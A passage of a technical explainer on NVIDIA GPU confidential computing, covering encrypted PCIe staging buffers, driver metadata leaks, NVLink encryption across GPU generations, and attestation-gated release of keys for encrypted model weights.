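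Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region, where data stays protected while the GPU works on it. A small part stays open for exchanging encrypted data. Once a computing engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from accessing anything outside, and any attempt causes a memory fault. The copy engines can write outside the region, but their hardware encrypts whatever leaves it. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't simply copy the weights to open memory for the host to collect.

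### How one weight tensor reaches the GPU

A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. Suppose the hospital's language model has a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each, or about 34 megabytes. The serving software has decrypted it from disk into the CVM's private memory and now needs it on the GPU:

1. The software calls CUDA's usual copy function. The CUDA driver encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, using a copy engine's 256-bit key for data going to the GPU.
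2. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short value calculated from the key and the ciphertext.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and the tag to the unprotected staging buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA).
5. The copy engine calculates the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags don't match and the transfer fails.
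6. If the tags match, the engine writes the decrypted tensor to the protected region.

Results return by the same route, encrypted with the key for the other direction. The white paper describes this route in general terms, but some details are inferred because part of the process happens inside CUDA's closed code. Gu, Valdez and colleagues saw the CUDA driver obtain the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

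Existing programs mostly run without changes, because the driver does the encryption for them. The exceptions are functions that depend on direct access to memory. For example, a program can't register its own private memory for the GPU to read. A network card also can't send data straight into GPU memory, a technique large AI clusters use to avoid passing it through the processor.

### The counter that defeats replay

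An attacker who can't read or alter a message may still be able to send it twice. Suppose the host saves the ciphertext of one prompt and later puts it in the staging buffer in place of the next one. The old message still has a correct tag, so a check of the tag alone would accept it.

AES-GCM prevents replay with an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit value used to compute both the ciphertext and the authentication tag. The CVM and the GPU each keep a copy of the IV and advance it after every message. If the host replays message 500 when the next message should be 501, the GPU calculates the tag with the IV for 501, and the check fails. The check also fails if the host drops or reorders messages.

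The changing IV also makes identical messages look different. AMD's memory encryption lacks this property, so a hypervisor could see when a CVM's data returned to an earlier value. On the PCIe link, the host can't tell whether the hospital has sent the same prompt twice. It can still see when the CVM sends data and how much, because AES-GCM doesn't change a message's length.

The same key and IV must never encrypt two different messages, so the driver needs a new key before the IVs run out. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, an application will crash when its IVs run out in the multi-GPU mode for Hopper. Probably only part of the 96-bit IV counts messages and the rest identifies the channel, since counting through all 96 bits would take more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second.

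The white paper states that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but the release notes from the same month list key replacement as unsupported both in that multi-GPU mode and on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In both cases, customers have to restart the CVM to get new keys.

### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

The tensor is now in GPU memory. Whether Blackwell hardware encrypts it there depends on the product, and descriptions of Blackwell conflict on this point.

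NVIDIA's release notes have nearly identical entries for two Blackwell GPUs: the B200, a data-centre GPU for large models, and the RTX PRO 6000 server card. Only the RTX PRO 6000 entry states that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, and the B200 most likely doesn't either, so memory encryption can't be assumed for Blackwell GPUs in general. The notes don't cover the newer B300.

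This difference fits how the products are built. The H100 and B200 use HBM, which is inside the same package as the GPU chip. To probe the connections, an attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy it. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks like this from confidential mode's guarantees. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, where a probe is easier to attach.

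For most customers, the firewall matters more than memory encryption. Even if the B200's memory holds unencrypted weights, software on the host can't read them without exploiting a flaw in the GPU's access controls.

### Six routes between the CVM and the GPU

Besides transferring weights and prompts, the driver sends commands, receives error reports and asks the GPU to erase memory, often through code that NVIDIA wrote before confidential mode existed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic by logging what the drivers sent and examining the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could.

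| Traffic | What is exposed | What a hostile host could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths | Follow the driver's activity, guess some commands, possibly reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time each transfer takes | Tell large transfers from small ones |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves with each fault | Notice when a program makes a memory error |
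| Unified memory, which moves pages between processor and GPU | The queue used to set up secure channels | Observe the set-up and try to redirect it |
| Memory erasure | The erase commands and completion signals | See what the driver is erasing, and fake or change a completion signal |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The most serious confirmed leak is in the driver's commands. The driver encrypts their contents but leaves the headers and queue positions in plain text. The table that lists the queue's addresses begins with its own address, so a host can easily find the queue by checking the start of each 4-kilobyte page of memory for that page's own address. Long commands take up several places in the queue, and an observer can often identify a command from how many it needs.

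The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands. The paper demonstrates the leak but not this manipulation, so it is unclear how often the encryption's checks would catch it.

The GPUBreach attack worked because the driver used some values from the GPU without checking them, which is another reason to worry about the exposed headers. If the driver also uses any value in a plaintext header without checking it, a hostile host could supply a false one and attack the driver inside the CVM. Nobody has shown such an attack, but encrypting the headers, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues recommend, would make it much harder.

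The timing leak looks less useful to an attacker. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP during one CVM's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, but those between 8 and 256 bytes were hard to tell apart. The GSP mostly handles the driver's own small transfers, since large user data such as weights goes through the copy engines. So a host could learn something about the driver's activity, but probably not the length of a prompt.

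When unified memory starts up, the queues that specify which commands the GPU runs have to be in protected memory, but the CVM can't write there directly. The driver therefore sends signed commands to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of secure channels inside the protected region. Later commands are encrypted and sent through these channels. Only SEC2's own queue is exposed. A host could point that queue at commands of its choice, but SEC2 checks their signatures and should reject any that the driver didn't sign.

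The erasure problem arises because SEC2's hardware can decrypt but not encrypt, so SEC2 has to use an unprotected signal to report that it has finished erasing memory. A host could forge this signal so that the driver reuses memory before it is erased. The old data would still be inside the protected region, so the host would need a second flaw to read it. Newer drivers have a separate encryption key for erasure that nothing uses yet, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the erasure commands.

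The headers, queue pointers and completion signals are not encrypted, contrary to a literal reading of the white paper, which states that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be. None of the leaks exposed a model's weights, a user's prompt or an answer. The researchers tested driver versions 550 and 570 and reported their findings to NVIDIA. Later versions may behave differently.

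### What remains unknown about CUDA

CUDA's traffic matters most to customers because it includes the weights, prompts and answers. It is also the only one of the six that the researchers couldn't assess, because the CUDA library and its user-mode driver are closed source.

A running CUDA program sends five kinds of information to the GPU: the user's data, the program code, the arguments for each function, the settings for launching it, and the queues that schedule the work. Without confidential mode, the processor can write the arguments and launch settings directly to the GPU. In confidential mode, they should go through an encrypted route. The CUDA driver obtains SEC2 keys, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues speculate that SEC2 fetches and decrypts the arguments and settings.

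There is decent evidence that the bulk data is encrypted. NVIDIA describes the encryption, and the CUDA driver obtains the right keys and calls the right functions. It is less certain that smaller items, such as a function's arguments and launch settings, are encrypted. These often include the dimensions of the data, from which an observer could estimate the length of a prompt or the shape of a model. The kernel driver left this sort of supporting information unencrypted, so CUDA may not protect all of it either. Customers have to rely on NVIDIA's assurances unless NVIDIA publishes the code or lets outsiders audit it.

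### Letting the GPU into the CVM's private memory

With staging buffers, NVIDIA must find and protect every piece of data that passes through shared memory. The buffers also add copying and software encryption, whose overhead a later section covers. Another method avoids staging buffers by letting an approved GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

This method combines two standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a CVM accepts a device and what happens to the device afterwards. The GPU and the processor must both support these standards, which the processor does through Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO. Any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

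A trusted component called the TEE security manager coordinates the process. On Intel's processors this is the TDX Module, and on AMD's it is firmware on the security processor. Setting up a GPU takes roughly these steps:

1. The security manager authenticates the GPU over SPDM and installs IDE keys at both ends of the link.
2. The GPU locks its configuration so that the host can't change it after the check.
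3. The CVM receives evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware, and decides whether to accept it.
4. If it does, the IOMMU allows the GPU to use DMA on the CVM's private memory.

The host's operating system could in principle install the link keys, but the CVM would then have no basis for trusting them. Williams (2025) explains in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a message to Linux's maintainer, that the CVM needs to be able to check directly with the security manager whether a device can be trusted.

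Direct access would also let NVIDIA move command headers and completion signals out of shared memory, which should close several of the leaks above. But a staging buffer limits a compromised GPU's access to the CVM, because the GPU can access only what the CVM puts in the buffer. With direct access, a compromised GPU could read or change any private memory that the IOMMU opens to it, so the customer has to trust the GPU's firmware even more.

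### What works today

Customers should assume that their GPUs still use staging buffers. In one place, the white paper lists TDISP and IDE as an alternative for Blackwell with suitable processors and software, but in another it describes them as future features. The release notes for driver version 580 specify staging buffers for the B200, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that version 590 still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

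NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a B300 server with a newer driver, version 595. It does not mention TDISP, and it states that encryption slows transfers to the GPU. The host ran Linux 6.17, which predates Linux's built-in support for PCIe link encryption. The tests therefore almost certainly used staging buffers too.

Linux gained its first support with version 6.19, released in February 2026, but only for AMD's SEV-TIO and only for encrypting the link. Link encryption protects data from someone with a PCIe analyser, but the data is decrypted when it reaches the processor. The host can then read it unless it goes into private memory, which version 6.19 doesn't yet allow. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026), a summary of the release, therefore overstates the protection when it says that link encryption prevents the host's operating system from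 snooping on a CVM's traffic with a device.

*Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases for this work, in order: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, access to private memory, and device attestation. Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches were for the second phase.

Intel's support is at an earlier stage. In March, Xu (2026) proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in *PCI/TSM* and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive". In July, Tng (2026) was still commenting on that version of the patches on the kernel mailing list. Cloud providers can add unfinished patches to their own kernels, so some may offer direct access before standard Linux supports it, but they would still need a compatible GPU driver.

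### Which neighbour attacks are left?

Several of the neighbour attacks from earlier sections fail because the CVM has the whole GPU to itself. Other tenants can't time the GPU's address cache, memory barriers or page counters, and they can't hammer its memory rows. The reset between tenants erases what the CVM leaves behind. An ordinary virtual machine with a whole GPU would get much of this protection too.

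Confidential mode matters when a neighbour breaks into the host and gains the operator's powers, because the hardware is designed to withstand those powers. The neighbour could still shut down the CVM and observe the exposed headers and signals.

Confidential mode also disables the kind of performance counters that *NVBleed* used to spy on NVLink traffic. But the attacker read the counters on its own GPU, so this protects the victim only if the attacker's GPU is also in confidential mode, and not in its developer version, which re-enables the counters.

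These protections do not separate people who share a CVM. If the hospital's supplier runs several customers' containers in one CVM, one customer could exploit a flaw in the container toolkit, and the encryption wouldn't help because the attacker would already be inside the CVM. GPU Rowhammer might also work there, though its effect in confidential mode is still unknown.

Tenants in separate CVMs may still share the processor's caches and memory controllers. Song and colleagues measured delays at a shared memory controller that seem to come mainly from the IOMMU looking up addresses in main memory. The delays gave no usable signal when transfers went through a staging buffer, probably because the buffer is small and the GPU keeps reusing the same pages, so the IOMMU rarely has to look up new addresses. If so, direct access could bring the leak back, because the GPU would again read and write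 many different pages of main memory.

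## How does the protection reach several GPUs at once?

The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so confidential mode on a single GPU isn't enough for them. Splitting a model across GPUs sends data derived from users' prompts over the links between the GPUs. Each generation of NVIDIA hardware protects those links differently.

### What crosses the links

Suppose the hospital moves to a model the size of Qwen 3.5, the 397-billion-parameter model NVIDIA used in its speed tests of confidential mode. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 397 gigabytes. Five H100s have 400 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves almost nothing for the key-value cache, so the hospital would probably use all eight GPUs in a server.

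Tensor parallelism, one of several ways to divide the work, splits the weights of every layer among the GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result for every token, and the GPUs then add their parts together in an exchange called an all-reduce, usually twice per layer. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token, stored at two bytes each, needs 160 exchanges and produces about 2.6 megabytes of partial sums per token. A patient file of 10,000 tokens would produce 26 gigabytes of partial sums on every GPU. PCIe is too slow for this to work well. According to NVIDIA, PCIe on Blackwell carries 256 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, while NVLink carries 1,800.

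In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs, so a token's activations travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results travel back. The amount of traffic between two GPUs therefore depends on the text. Encryption hides the activations but not necessarily the amount of traffic.

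With data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has a complete copy of the model and handles different requests. The copies don't need to exchange data while answering questions, but during training they have to combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights that each copy calculates from its share of the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradients amount to 140 gigabytes per copy at every step. Gradients can reveal training examples, so they need as much protection as activations.

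### Eight Hopper GPUs and an unencrypted NVLink

NVIDIA originally treated NVLink as untrusted when protecting several Hopper GPUs together, so the sending GPU's copy engine had to encrypt the data and the receiving GPU's copy engine had to decrypt it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the tool that checks these servers says that passing data through the copy engines added delays and slowed some workloads.

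NVIDIA therefore created Protected PCIe mode, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends traffic between GPUs over it unencrypted. The mode became generally available for the H100 and H200 with driver version 570. The provider assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server to one confidential virtual machine (CVM). Traffic between the CVM and the GPUs still goes through staging buffers encrypted.

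This still protects the hospital from the operator's software. The switches belong to the CVM, so the hypervisor shouldn't be able to redirect activations to a GPU it controls. No other tenant uses the links, which rules out the NVLink timing attacks described earlier.

The hospital does have to trust everyone with physical access to the server, because an attacker who tapped the connections between the GPUs and the switches could read the activations. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed this and described the practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so a device that can decode its traffic is probably hard to obtain. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice slower or corrupted transfers.

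These obstacles would stop a technician with an ordinary PCIe analyser, but they are much less reassuring against a cloud provider or government that can afford to build its own equipment. An attacker with a working tap might also be able to change the activations undetected, since plain-text traffic has no authentication tags.

Protected PCIe mode also restricts software. NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, in this mode, and GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, not PCIe. Separate processes can't share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism. Some serving programs run one process per GPU and use this mechanism for faster exchanges, so in this mode they have to use NCCL instead.

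### How Blackwell encrypts NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Data no longer has to pass through the copy engines, and someone tapping the link would get only ciphertext.

Software support arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described CVMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed a limit of one GPU per CVM. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encryption on driver version 590. The 2026 releases of NVIDIA's confidential container software support several GPUs in one CVM on the B200 and, since version 1.1.0, on the B300.

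NVIDIA's white paper doesn't explain how the GPUs agree on keys. The driver in the CVM already has an authenticated, encrypted session with each GPU, so it could send them NVLink keys without revealing the keys to the host. The GPUs could also negotiate keys among themselves, provided each one checks the others' certificates. If every pair of GPUs had its own key, eight GPUs would need 28 keys and 72 GPUs would need 2,556.

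The design also determines whether the customer has to trust the switches. If the sending GPU encrypts data for the receiving GPU, a switch needs to read only the address and can forward the rest as ciphertext. A hostile switch could drop or delay traffic but couldn't read it. If each link has its own key instead, the switch has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again, so altered switch firmware could leak the data.

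NVIDIA's descriptions of attestation weakly suggest that Blackwell encrypts data from GPU to GPU. For Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs. The description for Blackwell mentions evidence from the GPU and the processor but not from the switches, though it is a short summary and may omit them.

### Why encryption conflicts with multicast

With multicast, a GPU sends data once and the NVSwitch copies it to all the others. NVSwitches can also add up the partial sums from an all-reduce. When eight GPUs do an all-reduce without this feature, each typically sends 1.75 times the size of its data. When the switch does the addition, each has to send only slightly more than the size of its data.

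Encryption between pairs of GPUs is difficult to combine with a switch that copies data to several GPUs or adds up their data. If the switch copies one ciphertext to seven GPUs, only the GPU with the matching key can decrypt it. A key shared by the whole group would let every GPU decrypt its copy, but the switch still couldn't add numbers that it can't decrypt.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list six multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. NVLink encryption can't be the reason, because that mode doesn't encrypt NVLink. NVIDIA doesn't explain the restriction.

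Multicast is probably unavailable in confidential mode on Blackwell, but this is unconfirmed and the evidence is indirect. When NVIDIA compared a B300 server with and without confidential mode, it ran the ordinary baseline without the symmetric-memory option of SGLang, the serving program. This option can use multicast to speed up exchanges between GPUs. NVIDIA may have left it off because it doesn't work in confidential mode. The comparison between the two settings would then be fair, but it would understate the slowdown relative to the fastest ordinary server. NVIDIA may also have had another reason for leaving the option off.

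### Which groupings are possible

NVIDIA's software supports the following arrangements on a server:

| Arrangement | Supported GPUs | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per CVM | H100, H200, B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 | None |
| All eight GPUs in one CVM | H100, H200 | Unencrypted NVLink |
| All eight GPUs in one CVM | B200, B300 | Encrypted NVLink |
| Two to seven GPUs of an eight-GPU server in one CVM | None | Not applicable |

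The provider has to choose one arrangement for the entire server. On Hopper, either all GPUs are in ordinary confidential mode, with up to eight CVMs that have one GPU each, or all are in Protected PCIe mode and belong to one CVM.

For Blackwell, NVIDIA's documents conflict. The white paper's phrase "up to eight GPUs" suggests a CVM could have two or four. But NVIDIA's later release notes contain the all-GPUs rule mentioned earlier, and the notes for version 1.1.0 list no change to it. Customers should follow the release notes, since these describe software they can install.

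Smaller groups should be easier to protect on Blackwell than on Hopper. In the shared NVSwitch model described earlier, the operator controls the Service VM, which controls the switches for all tenants. A hostile operator could misroute plain-text activations on Hopper, but would get only ciphertext on Blackwell if the GPUs encrypt their traffic for one another. NVIDIA may therefore allow smaller groups in future.

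Until then, a customer whose model needs two GPUs pays for eight. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each doesn't fit on one 80-gigabyte H100 but would fit on two. Storing the weights at lower precision or renting a single GPU with more memory would usually be cheaper than renting a mostly idle server.

### A rack as one protected area

NVLink can also connect GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs this way, which is useful for very large models, particularly those with many experts. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server rack* covered NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement that the next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, would support confidential computing across the whole system.

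NVIDIA's product page describes a "unified security domain" that includes 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus. Vera processors are Arm-compatible, so they can't use Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP and rely on their own confidential computing features.

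A rack is harder to protect than a server because its GPUs are in separate trays, each with its own processors and operating system. Before GPUs in two trays exchange keys, the system has to verify that both trays run the software the customer expects. Otherwise a hostile operator could add a tray that runs the operator's own software and receives the model's activations. NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how the rack prevents this.

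The multicast problem also applies to the rack's switches. NVIDIA advertises that NVLink 6 switches can perform part of an all-reduce, cutting its traffic by up to 50% and the running time of tensor parallelism by up to 20%. To do this in confidential mode, the switches would have to decrypt the data, so the customer would have to trust them. NVIDIA includes the links in the protected area, which is consistent with trusted switches, but the feature could also be off in confidential mode.

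### Is rack-scale protection available yet?

NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin platform's seven chips are in full production, but it is unclear whether customers can use the rack-scale confidential mode. CRN Asia reported that partners would offer products from the second half of 2026. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, though some of them may use it only on older GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential container software doesn't yet list any Rubin system as supported, so it is safest to treat the rack-scale mode as announced but not yet shipping.

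NVIDIA extended its support to more systems in October 2026. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), lists them as the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and two Rubin servers with Intel-compatible processors, HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8. It doesn't list Vera Rubin NVL72. Google Cloud is adding support to its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version of the Grace Blackwell rack.

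NVIDIA also announced Confidential Bare Metal, which protects a rented server without dividing it into virtual machines. The tenant controls the whole operating system, so there is no provider hypervisor to guard against. The remaining threats are the provider's management hardware, altered firmware and physical access. The Japanese columnist 林 (2026) writes in *NVIDIAがコンフィデンシャル・ベアメタルを発表、RubinやDSX OSで築く機密AI基盤* that the design combines protected data links, measurements of the system at start-up and hardware limits on access.

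This suits companies that train or run the largest models, because they often want their own kernel and drivers and can rent whole machines. It also gives them more work. According to 林, the provider looks after power, cooling, the network and the management controllers, while the tenant has to secure the operating system, run the key management service, and check the machine again after each reset before releasing any keys.

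### When a model spans several servers

GPUs that aren't connected by NVLink communicate through network cards. Confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which transfers data directly between the card and GPU memory, because the card is outside the protected area and the GPU's firewall blocks it. Opening the firewall would expose unencrypted activations to a device that the operator controls.

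With staging buffers, an activation takes a much longer route from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another:

1. The first GPU's copy engine encrypts the activation and writes it to a staging buffer.
2. The CVM copies it into private memory and decrypts it.
3. The CVM encrypts it again with a key that it shares with the CVM on the other server, and puts it in unprotected memory for the network card.
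4. The card sends it to the other server, where the second CVM decrypts it.
5. The second CVM encrypts it for its own GPU and writes it to another staging buffer.
6. The second GPU's copy engine fetches and decrypts it.

This takes three encryptions and three decryptions, and the processors do four of those six operations, two on each side. In the Vera Rubin rack, each GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, or 200 gigabytes per second. If one processor core can encrypt or decrypt about 5 gigabytes per second, which is a rough assumption, the sending side would need 80 cores per GPU to use all of that bandwidth, but a Vera processor has 88 cores for two GPUs. NVIDIA hasn't said whether Rubin will use staging buffers in confidential mode, but this estimate shows why they wouldn't work well for large clusters.

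### Letting the network card do the encryption

Rubin's network hardware can take over the encryption. The ConnectX-9 network card supports IPsec and PSP, two protocols for encrypting traffic between GPUs in different servers. The BlueField-4, a separate processor that manages networking and storage, can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second.

This protects the traffic from someone who taps a cable or controls a network switch, but not automatically from the operator. The card has to receive the data in plain text to encrypt it, so whoever controls its firmware and keys can read the data. NVIDIA designed BlueField-4 as a control point for the companies that run the infrastructure. That helps separate tenants, but it puts the device on the operator's side of the boundary.

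The card would have to join the protected area the same way a GPU does, through the TDISP and IDE standards from the previous section. ConnectX-9 supports secure boot and attestation, which this requires, but NVIDIA's description of the platform doesn't show that a CVM can accept the card and connect it directly to protected GPU memory.

PCIe link encryption has also had flaws. CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned that an attacker with physical or low-level access to the link might make the receiver accept stale or corrupted data. The remedy is a correction to the PCIe standard and new firmware from manufacturers. Operating systems and applications may not detect such an attack, so the customer would need to know that the firmware is up to date.

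### Sending less between servers

For now, the simplest design keeps each copy of a model inside one server. The hospital could run several eight-GPU CVMs and distribute requests among them over TLS. This is data parallelism, so the copies don't need to exchange activations. Most models fit on eight recent GPUs, so the hospital would need to consider fast links between servers only if it used an exceptionally large model or trained its own.

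If one server isn't enough, pipeline parallelism reduces the traffic between servers by giving each one a consecutive group of layers. In the earlier example, tensor parallelism produced 2.6 megabytes of partial sums per token. A pipeline sends only one set of activations from each server to the next, or about 16 kilobytes per token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is roughly 160 megabytes per second, which a CVM can easily encrypt in software. Passing through the staging buffers still delays each token, and several copies of a model that train together still have to combine their gradients.

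Key-value caches may also leave the server. NVIDIA's Rubin platform includes a shared storage layer for them on the network, so GPUs can reuse a long conversation without processing it again. Because the cache can reveal the prompt, a CVM would have to encrypt the cache before storing it, without sharing the key. NVIDIA describes the storage as secure but doesn't specify who would hold the keys.

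The table compares the protection of each link in confidential mode. The Rubin row describes what NVIDIA has announced.

| Generation | PCIe | GPU memory | NVLink | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted through staging buffers | Closed to the host, not encrypted | Unencrypted with eight GPUs; unused with one | No direct transfers from GPU memory; the CVM has to encrypt |
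| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted through staging buffers | Closed to the host; probably not encrypted on the B200, unclear on the B300 | Encrypted with eight GPUs; unused with one | Same as Hopper as of August 2025 for the B200; not confirmed for the B300 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encrypted, method not specified | Protected, but encryption not confirmed | Encrypted across 72 GPUs | The network card can encrypt; protection from the operator not confirmed |

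## How can a remote party check that the protection is on?

A remote party can ask the hardware for signed reports and compare them with values it already trusts. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) with a GPU needs at least two reports, because neither the processor's report nor the GPU's covers the other device. The verifier, the party that checks the reports, also has to make sure they come from the machine it is connected to. Researchers showed in 2026 that several products got this last check wrong.

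### The GPU's chain of proof

NVIDIA burns a unique, secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacturing, and the key can't be changed afterwards. Gu, Valdez and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents and driver code that only SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, can access it.

The GPU signs its reports with another key, the attestation key. It derives this key at start-up by mixing the fused secret with measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the code changes. New firmware therefore gives the GPU a new attestation key, which helps if a flaw in the old version leaked the old key.

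Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | What it links | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key to this GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The identity key to NVIDIA's provisioning authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioning authority to the authority for this GPU model | The NVIDIA driver |
| Model | The model authority to NVIDIA's root key | The NVIDIA driver |
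| Root | Nothing further, since the root key signs its own certificate | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because a compromised driver could present an entirely fake chain, including the root. The verifier then queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key leaked.

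The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses these versions to download matching reference files, which list the hashes NVIDIA considers correct. NVIDIA signs the files through a separate certificate chain. If any hash in the report doesn't match an allowed value, the verifier should reject the GPU. If they all match, the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

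### The CVM's own report

The processor's report works on the same principle. On AMD's chips, the security processor signs it with a key that its firmware derives from secrets in the chip and from the firmware's version. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra step in Intel's process. The CVM gets a report from the TDX Module and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own protected area on the host. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with a key covered by Intel's certificates.

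| | NVIDIA GPU | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report measures | GPU firmware and configuration | The CVM's contents at launch, firmware versions, policy settings | The CVM's contents at launch, later start-up steps, firmware versions |
| Who supplies the reference values | NVIDIA | Whoever built the CVM's software; AMD for firmware versions | Whoever built the CVM's software; Intel for firmware versions |
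| Data the requester can add | A nonce | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Signature on the report | ECDSA, curve P-384 | ECDSA, curve P-384 | ECDSA, curve P-256 |
| Certificates above it | ECDSA, curve P-384 | RSA, 4,096 bits | ECDSA, curve P-256 |

A nonce is a random number that the verifier uses only once. If it appears in the signed report, the report must be newer than the request.

In practice, checking a GPU differs from checking a virtual machine mainly in who supplies the reference values. NVIDIA publishes them for its GPUs, but AMD and Intel can't know which software a customer meant to run in the virtual machine. The processor measures whatever the hypervisor loads, harmless or not, so the verifier needs its own list of acceptable measurements.

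### Releasing the key to encrypted weights

Suppose the hospital's model belongs to a developer who wants to license it without letting the hospital or the cloud provider copy the weights. The developer can supply the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a CVM that passes the checks. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this arrangement, and ENCLAVEX adds the GPU's report. A careful version of the exchange goes as follows:

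1. The developer sends the hospital the encrypted weights. The key stays on the developer's key server, together with a list of acceptable measurements.
2. The hospital's CVM starts and asks the key server for the key. The server replies with a nonce.
3. A program in the CVM sends this nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns its signed report and certificates.
4. The CVM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It hashes the public key, the nonce and the GPU's report together, and puts the result in the 64 free bytes of the processor's report.
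5. The processor signs its report, and the CVM sends both reports, the certificates and the public key to the server.
6. The server checks everything. If all is well, it encrypts the weights' key with the CVM's public key and sends it.
7. The CVM decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights in protected memory, and loads them onto the GPU over the encrypted PCIe route.

Each check blocks a different attack:

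| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The processor's signature leads to AMD's or Intel's root | The operator writes a fake report in software, and an ordinary virtual machine gets the key |
| The processor's firmware is recent, and its maker hasn't revoked its certificate | The operator reads the CVM's memory through a known flaw |
| The CVM's launch measurement is on the developer's list | A genuine CVM runs a program that copies the weights out |
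| The CVM's debugging functions are off | The hypervisor reads the CVM's memory through them |
| The 64 bytes match the hash from step 4 | An attacker sends someone else's genuine report with their own public key, and receives the weights' key |
| The GPU's signature leads to the verifier's copy of NVIDIA's root | A program that imitates a GPU receives the weights |
| NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates | An attacker imitates a GPU with a stolen key |
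| The GPU's measurements match the reference values | The GPU runs firmware with a known flaw |
| Confidential mode is on, and not in its developer version | The host reads GPU memory, or performance counters that the normal mode disables |
| The GPU's report contains the nonce | The operator replays a report from before a change to the GPU |

A CVM can pass all of these checks and still be unsafe if the measurements cover too little. Confidential AI explains that the basic report covers only what the CVM contains at launch. Two containers that start later in the same CVM have identical reports, so either could request a key meant for the other. The CVM's own software has to identify the container and include that identity in the 64 bytes.

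People who manage the CVM are another risk. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues point out that this would give administrators access to the data in an attested CVM. ENCLAVEX therefore uses a small kernel module, which the launch measurement covers, to hash the AI application while it runs. The key server releases secrets only to an application with the right hash, and the CVM's kernel can't produce memory dumps.

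### What ties the GPU's report to this CVM?

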